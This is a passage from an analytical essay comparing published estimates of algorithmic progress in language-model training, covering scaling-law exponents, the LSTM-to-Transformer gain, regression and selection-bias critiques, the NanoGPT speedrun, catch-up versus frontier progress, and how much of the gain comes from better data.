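Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected that the learning-rate decay affected the exponent, but it made little difference. The final step reproduces their result with a constant learning rate.

All three causes did the most harm at small scale. Correcting the warm-up and the optimizer settings lowered the loss substantially for small budgets and only marginally for large ones. A baseline with this problem has a curve that looks too steep, because part of the improvement with scale comes from the bad settings mattering less. Extrapolating that curve underestimates the compute the old recipe needs, so the calculated gain is too small. Settings that suit small models but get worse with size have the opposite effect.

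Pearce and Song showed that good training runs could have led to much the same mistake. Kaplan and colleagues excluded the embedding parameters, which represent the vocabulary, from their count of model size. These make up about half of a model with 10 million other parameters and a negligible share of a very large one. Pearce and Song assumed Hoffmann's formula was correct, used it to simulate 20 models with sizes in Kaplan's range, and counted parameters the way Kaplan had. The simulated models gave an exponent of 0.74 with the original constants and 0.78 with the refitted ones.

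When embedding parameters are left out of the count, the true relationship between compute and optimal model size is a curve rather than a power law, so a straight line fitted to small models has the wrong slope for large ones. In a check with five real models of 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters, the exponent was 0.49 with all parameters counted and 0.74 without the embeddings. Pearce and Song consider the parameter count the main cause of the discrepancy between the Kaplan and Chinchilla exponents. In Porian's experiments, counting the output layer closes a little under half of the gap, but that gap is measured from an exponent of 0.88, before Kaplan's own correction.

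Gundlach and colleagues avoid the counting error by measuring operations with a profiler, but their models are still small enough for the vocabulary to dominate. The largest LSTM has a width of 384 and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so embeddings take up 19.3 million of its 20.5 million parameters. In the largest Transformer, the share is about 44%. If the LSTM kept its single layer as it grew, it would need over 600 million parameters before the recurrent part, which gives it a memory, was as large as the embeddings. The fitted LSTM curve therefore describes models whose parameters are mostly embeddings. Larger LSTMs might follow a steeper or flatter curve, but nobody has tested this.

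### Alternatives to a long extrapolation

Measuring the gain at the loss of a real older run doesn't require extending the older recipe's curve, but the result is then the compute saved in matching that older run, not the compute the older recipe would need to match a current model. Even if the older run is hypothetical, measuring at its loss reduces the error. With the rounded fits, a modern Transformer would match an LSTM trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP using about 365 times less compute. Raising or lowering the LSTM's exponent by 0.0065, with its loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, moves this gain between 140 and 980. That is a sevenfold range, compared with a 74-fold range for the published total. The range is narrower because the LSTM's curve extends only to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, rather than to 4.4 × 10²⁵, and because the Transformer's steeper curve magnifies errors in loss less.

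Researchers who need the gain at the newer run can report a lower bound, as Davidson and colleagues did with pairs of published models. For a baseline curve, the bound is the compute of the largest baseline run divided by the compute of a newer run that beat it. Hernandez and Brown describe an earlier example, a benchmark of 1,892 optimization problems that recorded a time of 30,000 seconds whenever a program hadn't found the best solution by then. Older programs probably hit this limit more often, so the measured speedup was conservative.

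This bound weakens quickly as the Transformer runs get larger. A Transformer trained with slightly more than 7.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP beats the largest LSTM, so its gain is above about 13. One trained with 10¹⁷ FLOP beats the same LSTM by far more, but the bound on its gain is only 1. Applying the bound of 13 to larger runs requires assuming that the two curves don't converge. This assumption is much weaker than assuming they are straight lines for another eight orders of magnitude, and it is enough for anyone who only needs to know that the gain is large.

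If extrapolation is unavoidable, researchers can test it by fitting the baseline curve without its largest run and then predicting that run's loss. A good fit to the other runs doesn't guarantee an accurate extrapolation. *Skaling* (2026) compares how well different formulas predict loss inside and outside the fitted range. On one set of runs, Hoffmann's formula explained 99.5% of the variance, yet its error on the most distant runs was about three times its error inside the range, or about four times with a sparser selection of runs. The paper's new formula nearly halved the error inside the range on the full set, but was barely more accurate than Hoffmann's on the distant runs.

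The held-out run has to use enough compute beyond the fitted runs to reveal an error in the curve. If the LSTM's exponent is wrong by 10%, the predicted reducible loss half an order of magnitude beyond those runs changes by less than 1%, which random variation between runs could hide. A run at 10¹⁹ FLOP would be much more informative, because the current fit predicts a loss of 4.02 there and a 10% error in the exponent would change that prediction by about 0.08. This run would use a hundred times the compute of the largest LSTM in the study, but less than a thousandth of the compute that the 2023 comparison assumes for the Transformer alone.

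Anyone publishing a gain should also report the largest budget at which each recipe was trained and the budget to which each curve was extended. For the total gain of 3,360, the LSTM was trained at up to about 10¹⁷ FLOP, and its curve was extended to about 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

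## Why do published estimates differ so widely?

Published estimates of how fast training methods improve range from about 1.6-fold to 60-fold a year. Over six years, the lower rate compounds to a 17-fold gain and the higher one to a 47-billion-fold gain. Even a tenfold yearly rate is hard to believe over such a period. Epoch AI points out that it would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as compute-efficient as GPT-2, which is almost six years older and not very different in its algorithms.

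Much of the spread arises because the estimates measure different things. The table compares seven estimates by what was held fixed, the baseline, the performance level, and whether the baseline was extrapolated.

| Estimate | Held fixed | Baseline | Performance level | Baseline extrapolated? | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image-classification accuracy | AlexNet | AlexNet's final accuracy | No | 1.7 |
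| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Loss on standard test texts | Average practice of an earlier year | Any level, with one rate for all | Yes, by a formula | 2.8 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Loss on web text | LSTM | Predicted loss of a 2023 Transformer | Yes, by over eight orders of magnitude | 2.1 |
| NanoGPT speedrun | Loss, model size and data | GPT-2-style recipe | Loss of 3.28 | No | 1.6 |
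| Patel and Han | Average score on ten benchmarks | GPT-2 recipe and 2019 data | The baseline's score at 10¹⁹ FLOP | No | 1.6 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Capability on a combined scale | Earlier frontier models, with a slope from Llama models | Frontier models | Yes, along the Llama slope | 6 |
| MIRI | Score on a benchmark index | First model to reach each score | Twelve score levels | No | 16 to 60 |

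The rates for AlexNet and the LSTM spread the total gains of 44 and 3,360 evenly over seven and eleven years.

The three lowest rates come from small models measured against a trained baseline. The two highest come from benchmark scores of recent commercial and open models. Those scores also reflect training after the main run and better data, both of which the lowest rates mostly leave out.

### The speedrun and its seven years

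The NanoGPT speedrun fixes the dataset and the target loss of 3.28, and limits the model to about 124 million active parameters. Gundlach estimated the FLOP used for each record and calculated a gain of about 1.6-fold a year for GPT-2-style training from 2019 to 2026. Nearly all of the time saved came from doing fewer operations. Faster software and better chip use added only a factor of about 1.1.

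A yearly rate depends on the number of years the gain is spread over. The contest's baseline dates from 2024, and the record time has since fallen about 33-fold, which would be a gain of four- to sixfold a year. Gundlach gets a rate of 1.6-fold a year by spreading the gain over seven years, because the starting program trains a model in the style of GPT-2, which came out in 2019. That is reasonable if many of the early records only added improvements the field had already found, but the 1.6 figure should not be used as the pace of the contest.

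The fixed dataset also keeps the rate low. Gundlach estimates that better text, a better choice of dataset size and fewer repeated passes would together raise the total gain from about 30 to about 300, which is equivalent to 2.2-fold a year. This extra factor of ten is uncertain because OpenAI published little about how it trained GPT-2.

Two estimates from Gundlach give similar annual rates but disagree about the years they both cover. The speedrun estimate is 1.6-fold a year, and Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction of progress since 2012 gives 1.58-fold a year at 10¹⁸ FLOP. But from 2019 to 2023, the reconstruction gives a total gain of 2.85-fold, while the speedrun rate gives 6.77-fold. Gundlach suggests that some speedrun tricks work only at the speedrun's model size and that the reconstruction probably misses some innovations.

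### A regression with no trained baseline

*Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates the gain without training any older method. Ho and colleagues gathered published results for language models from 2012 to 2023 on three standard test texts, and they had enough information to use 231 models. Following the approach Erdil and Besiroglu had used for image classifiers, they fitted a scaling formula in which parameters and data become more effective every year:

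L = A / (N · e^(pt))^α + B / (D · e^(qt))^β

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the amount of training text, and t the time in years since a reference date. The fit determines p and q, the yearly growth rates of parameter efficiency and data efficiency. A model published two years after the reference date has the loss that the earlier methods would have reached with e^(2p) times the parameters and e^(2q) times the text. Compute is proportional to N times D, so the gain over t years is

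G = e^((p + q)t)

and the compute needed for a given loss halves every ln 2/(p + q) years. If p + q is 1, that is every 8.3 months.

The baseline in this method is the average practice of an earlier year, which the formula extends to any budget, rather than a recipe that anyone could run. Anything that lowered the loss over time without more parameters or text counts as progress, including cleaner data. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* compares this kind of estimate to economists' measure of productivity, which is the growth in output that growth in inputs doesn't explain.

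In the original version of *Algorithmic progress in language models*, the preferred fit gives a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3. In the conference version, the preferred fit gives 6.1 months, and pooling all the formulas the researchers tried gives 7.5. The headline estimate is still about 8 months, but its 90% interval is 2 to 22 months, or a yearly gain of 1.5-fold to 64-fold.

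The paper's best-known figure, a gain of about 22,000 between 2014 and 2023, comes from compounding such a rate over nine years. It requires a halving time of about 7.5 months, and a halving time of 8.4 months would give only 7,400. Ho and colleagues call the extrapolation naive and note that they observe no gain as large as 10,000 in their data.

### When better methods and larger datasets go together

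The regression assumes that every developer's methods are equally good in any given year. Whitfill (2025) points out in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that this can bias the result, because developers choose how much data and compute to use after seeing how well their methods work.

If the developers with the most data also have the best methods, the regression attributes some of the methods' benefit to data, because it measures data but not the quality of methods. The measured rate of progress is then too low. If developers with better methods use less data, the measured rate is too high. Whitfill finds both cases plausible. A firm with a strong data pipeline probably has good algorithms too, but a firm that can already beat its rivals has less reason to collect more text.

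For a simplified case in which data is the only input, Whitfill's algebra reduces to

measured rate = (q − c · s) / (1 + c)

where q is the true yearly growth rate of data efficiency and s is the growth rate of dataset size. The constant c describes how methods vary with dataset size among models from the same year. If c is −0.25, a developer with twice as much data has methods about 16% less efficient. Suppose efficiency and dataset size both grow 2.7-fold a year, so q and s are 1. With c at −0.25, the regression would measure 5.3-fold progress a year, and with c at +0.25 it would measure 1.8-fold.

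Whitfill also ran simulations using the dataset sizes and dates from the original study, with true progress set to 45% a year. A correlation of 0.5 between dataset size and method quality lowered the estimate to 16.5%, and a correlation of −0.5 raised it to 93%. These figures depend on how much the simulated methods differ between developers, which nobody has measured.

The objection became known for a larger number, Whitfill's first-pass estimate that the rate of progress is about nine times too high. Calculating the rate involves dividing by the data exponent β, which the regression puts at about 0.04 and experiments with a fixed recipe put at around 0.37. In the Epoch AI article, Anson Ho calls this argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper. If the correction applied in full to both parameters and data, the gain of 22,000 would shrink to its ninth root, about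 3.

The factor of nine is probably much too large. The regression omits irreducible loss, so it fits flatter curves. In Hoffmann's formula the data exponent is 0.28, but for a model with 500 million parameters and 10 billion tokens, total loss falls only as about the 0.065 power of the data. Omitting irreducible loss shrinks the measured effect of time by the same proportion as the exponent, so their ratio changes little. Ho and colleagues found that adding an irreducible loss term left the halving time unchanged in practice.

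Selection alone can't plausibly explain such a low exponent either. It would require c to be about −0.89, meaning that a developer with ten times the data would have methods nearly eight times less efficient. With that value and the measured rate of progress, the formula above implies that methods improved only if datasets grew by less than about 15% a year, and they grew much faster. Whitfill cautions that the exponents could differ for many other reasons.

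Selection bias remains a good reason to distrust the regression's precision, but the direction of the bias is unknown. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* avoids part of the problem by estimating the effect of compute within families of Llama models, where the recipe stays the same. However, its slope depends on only 12 models.

### What the Transformer was worth

The clearest disagreement about a single invention is over the Transformer. Ho and colleagues added a Transformer term to their regression and found that the architecture lowered the loss by 4.6%. Because their scaling curves are flat, that small reduction converts to a compute-equivalent gain of 7.2, with a 95% interval of 3.3 to 45.7. Gundlach and colleagues put the gain from replacing the LSTM with the Transformer at 352 for a 2023 compute budget, even with Kaplan's rule for splitting compute.

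The two studies also disagree about the Transformer's share of total progress, which on a logarithmic scale is about 20% in the regression and 72% in the reconstruction. The regression suggests steady progress from many sources, while the reconstruction suggests a rare jump followed by small refinements.

Some of the difference comes from using different definitions. The regression compares 103 Transformers with 127 other models, which include several kinds of network besides the LSTM. It also uses the same exponents for both groups, so the gain barely changes with scale, rising from 6.6 at 10²² FLOP to 7.2 at 10²⁵ FLOP.

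At small scale the two studies are compatible. Gundlach and colleagues found that their retro Transformer had a gain of only about 6 over the LSTM, and they estimate that all the progress they account for comes to about 20-fold at 10¹⁶ FLOP. The two studies' estimates differ at budgets where nobody has trained an LSTM, because the regression assumes that the gain stays nearly constant, while the reconstruction extrapolates two diverging curves, so its gain grows with compute.

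The historical data can't settle this, because Ho and colleagues found that formulas with different kinds of exponents, including ones that change over time, predicted held-out results about as well as their preferred formula. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* says that Gundlach's experiments "show conclusively" that a single multiplier is the wrong model. The experiments are good evidence of that for the LSTM and Transformer at the sizes trained, but weaker evidence of how large the gain is at 10²² FLOP.

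### Catching up and moving the frontier

Unlike the others, the highest rates in the table measure how quickly the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls after a model first reaches it. MIRI calls this catch-up progress and distinguishes it from frontier progress, which is the improvement that better methods bring to the most capable model a given budget can produce. Catch-up progress is easier to measure because both models exist, while measuring frontier progress requires estimating what the older methods would have achieved with more compute.

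Catch-up can be faster because a follower can train on text that the leading model generated, or distil that model directly. The follower also knows that the goal is achievable and may know how the leader achieved it. The first model to reach a level often uses more compute than necessary, because its developer cared more about reaching that level than about saving compute.

Suppose training methods improve threefold in a year, the first model used three times the compute its developer's methods required, and learning from its output saves another factor of three. A follower could match that model a year later with 1/27 of the compute. The next frontier model would benefit only from the threefold improvement in methods, since it has no stronger model to learn from.

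MIRI's data show how much an estimate can depend on how wasteful the first model was. At an index score of 45, the required compute appears to fall 30,000-fold a year. The line for that score starts with xAI's Grok 3, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with far less estimated compute. The analysis notes that algorithmic progress in that week was not large enough to explain the difference.

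The rates at the other levels range from about 2 to 210, and each line is based on two to eight models. The median is 16, and a subjectively weighted average is about 60. A commenter argued that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, both trained with unusually large amounts of compute for their ability, were responsible for the results. Removing them left the median at 16 and lowered the average to 44, and the commenter withdrew the claim. The average's sensitivity to these two models is still a reason to prefer the median.

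Inference compute, which a model uses to produce answers, also inflates the rate. MIRI compares Qwen2.5-72B with Qwen3-30B-A3B, a reasoning model released seven and a half months later. The newer model does better with about a tenth of the training compute, but it writes so many more tokens that it costs more to run. MIRI counts the whole difference as progress because it says running costs are usually small compared with what a malicious user could afford. Someone estimating the total cost of a capability would count less of it.

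*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* leaves out models known to be distilled, because their training compute doesn't include the larger model they learned from. Excluding them suits a measure of frontier progress. MIRI includes them because developers behind the frontier can use existing models. The paper's check with capability bands, which works much like MIRI's method, has a median of about 10× a year. The difference between 10× and 16× is small for data this noisy.

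Even within the paper's main method, the choice of models changes the rate. Following the most capable models gives sixfold a year, while following the models with the best methods for their compute gives ninefold. The rates can differ because a developer can hold the capability record by spending more, even without the best methods.

Much of the dispute between MIRI and the commenter disappeared when they agreed on one quantity to predict. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, used an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. MIRI predicted that a year later, a comparable model would need as little as about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, a 20-fold reduction. The commenter predicted about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, a 13-fold reduction.

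### How much of the gain is better data?

*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), an essay by Beren Millidge, argues that what researchers call algorithmic progress has mostly been progress in data. The historical regression can't test this claim because it can't separate the effect of cleaner text from the effect of an algorithm that learns more from the same text.

Patel and Han's experiment for the Dwarkesh Podcast tests it directly. They used one public recipe and one public dataset for each year, at five compute budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and the datasets from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb, which uses a classifier to select web pages. For each combination and budget, they varied the model size to find the best split of compute between parameters and training text.

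Their gains of 12.0 from data and 3.7 from model recipes amount to 1.51-fold and 1.24-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, data contributed about two thirds of the separate gains, so "mostly data" is accurate for this experiment, but model recipes still contributed about a third.

By Hoffmann's rule, a training budget of 10¹⁹ FLOP needs about 6 billion tokens, and OpenWebText, the 2019 baseline's dataset, has about 9 billion. The gain of 12 must therefore come mainly from the content of the newer dataset, not its size. At larger budgets OpenWebText would be too small, which would make the gain from newer datasets larger.

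Patel and Han also expect an effect in the opposite direction. A small model has little capacity, so it benefits from careful filtering, while a large model may do better with more text of lower average quality. They don't know which effect is larger at the scale of commercial models.

Estimates also depend on the choice of benchmarks. Models trained on the Pile, a dataset that includes medical papers, legal opinions, patents and code, scored much lower than those trained on the older OpenWebText. The tests are in ordinary English, so knowing about patents does little to raise a score. The GPT-NeoX recipe also scored below GPT-2's at 10¹⁹ FLOP, but it had a lower loss on a set of educational web pages. Using perplexity instead, as one reader recommended, would make the result depend on the test text.

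The study probably understates the value of model recipes. All runs used the same tokenizer and a context of 2,048 tokens, which hides any gain from better tokenizers or from handling long documents. Many inventions also keep very large runs stable or make them fit in memory, problems that don't arise in small runs. Patel and Han consider solving these problems the main contribution of model research and warn against concluding that model research mattered less than data.

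These exclusions help explain why their joint rate, 1.57-fold a year, is far below the regression's 2.8-fold. The regression covers larger models and better tokenizers, and it starts before the Transformer.

Researchers still disagree about how much better training text contributes. Gundlach suspects that, at a fixed dataset size, better text was worth only a factor of two to four between GPT-2 and the FineWeb datasets, and that larger datasets with fewer repeated passes explain much of the rest. Patel and Han estimate a factor of 12. Their newest dataset is more recent and their benchmarks are different, but the two estimates are hard to reconcile unless much of the factor of 12 is specific to those benchmarks.

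### Multipliers that laboratories claim

AI laboratories publish a multiplier for one change more often than a yearly rate. Moonshot AI's 1.9 for Muon over AdamW is a multiplier of this kind, and so is the gain of 7 for mixture-of-experts models over dense Transformers at 10²² FLOP.

At 2.8-fold a year, a change with a gain of 1.9 would be worth about seven months of progress, and one with a gain of 7 nearly two years, if the previous recipe didn't already include it. DeepSeek-V3 already uses a mixture of experts, so a successor can't gain another factor of 7 by adopting one. Many of the multipliers published in a year are measured against baselines that the leading developers had already abandoned, so adding them all up would overstate those developers' progress.

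Published multipliers also come from the ideas that succeeded. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who worked on the pretraining of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." A developer's actual yearly gain depends on how many of its ideas still work at large scale.

Laboratories sometimes state yearly rates, but with too little detail to place them in the table. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy estimates the gain from improvements after the main training run at threefold a year, but calls the estimate informal and doesn't explain it. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes Amodei's guess of about fourfold a year, which also lacks a baseline and a level of performance.

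### Disagreements that a common definition wouldn't remove

Similar estimates may measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists Amodei's guess alongside the regression's halving time of 8 months and a threefold yearly fall from a study of AI prices. All three correspond to halving times of 6 to 8 months. But the regression measures the training compute needed to reach a given loss, Amodei's guess is closer to the cost of training, and the price study measures the cost of running a finished model. These quantities need not fall at the same rate, so the agreement is weak evidence for any of the estimates.

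One factual disagreement is over the slope of the baseline curve. Using the same definition and capability scores, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates progress of fourfold a year with the slope from the Llama 2 family and 20-fold a year with the slope from Llama 3.1. The researchers find the Llama 3.1 figure suspicious but can't explain it. Distilling the smaller models in that family could have made the curve unusually flat, but as far as they know, Meta didn't do this.

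Comparing two models gives a rough check on the estimates. Epoch AI compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025. Both used about the same amount of training compute, but gpt-oss-20b does far better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Using the scores of other GPT models to convert that difference into training compute gives a gain of two- to fivefold a year. Ho's best guess in the same article is higher, about tenfold a year, because it includes training after the main run. His 80% interval is 2 to 50, while MIRI gives 2 to 200 for catch-up progress.

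More results from released models would narrow these intervals only slowly, because developers rarely release the most helpful results, which are those for the same training recipe at several compute budgets. Nobody outside OpenAI can see how GPT-4's recipe would have performed with ten times the compute. A developer could find out by retraining an old recipe at several larger budgets, but it would have to devote that compute to models it has no other use for.
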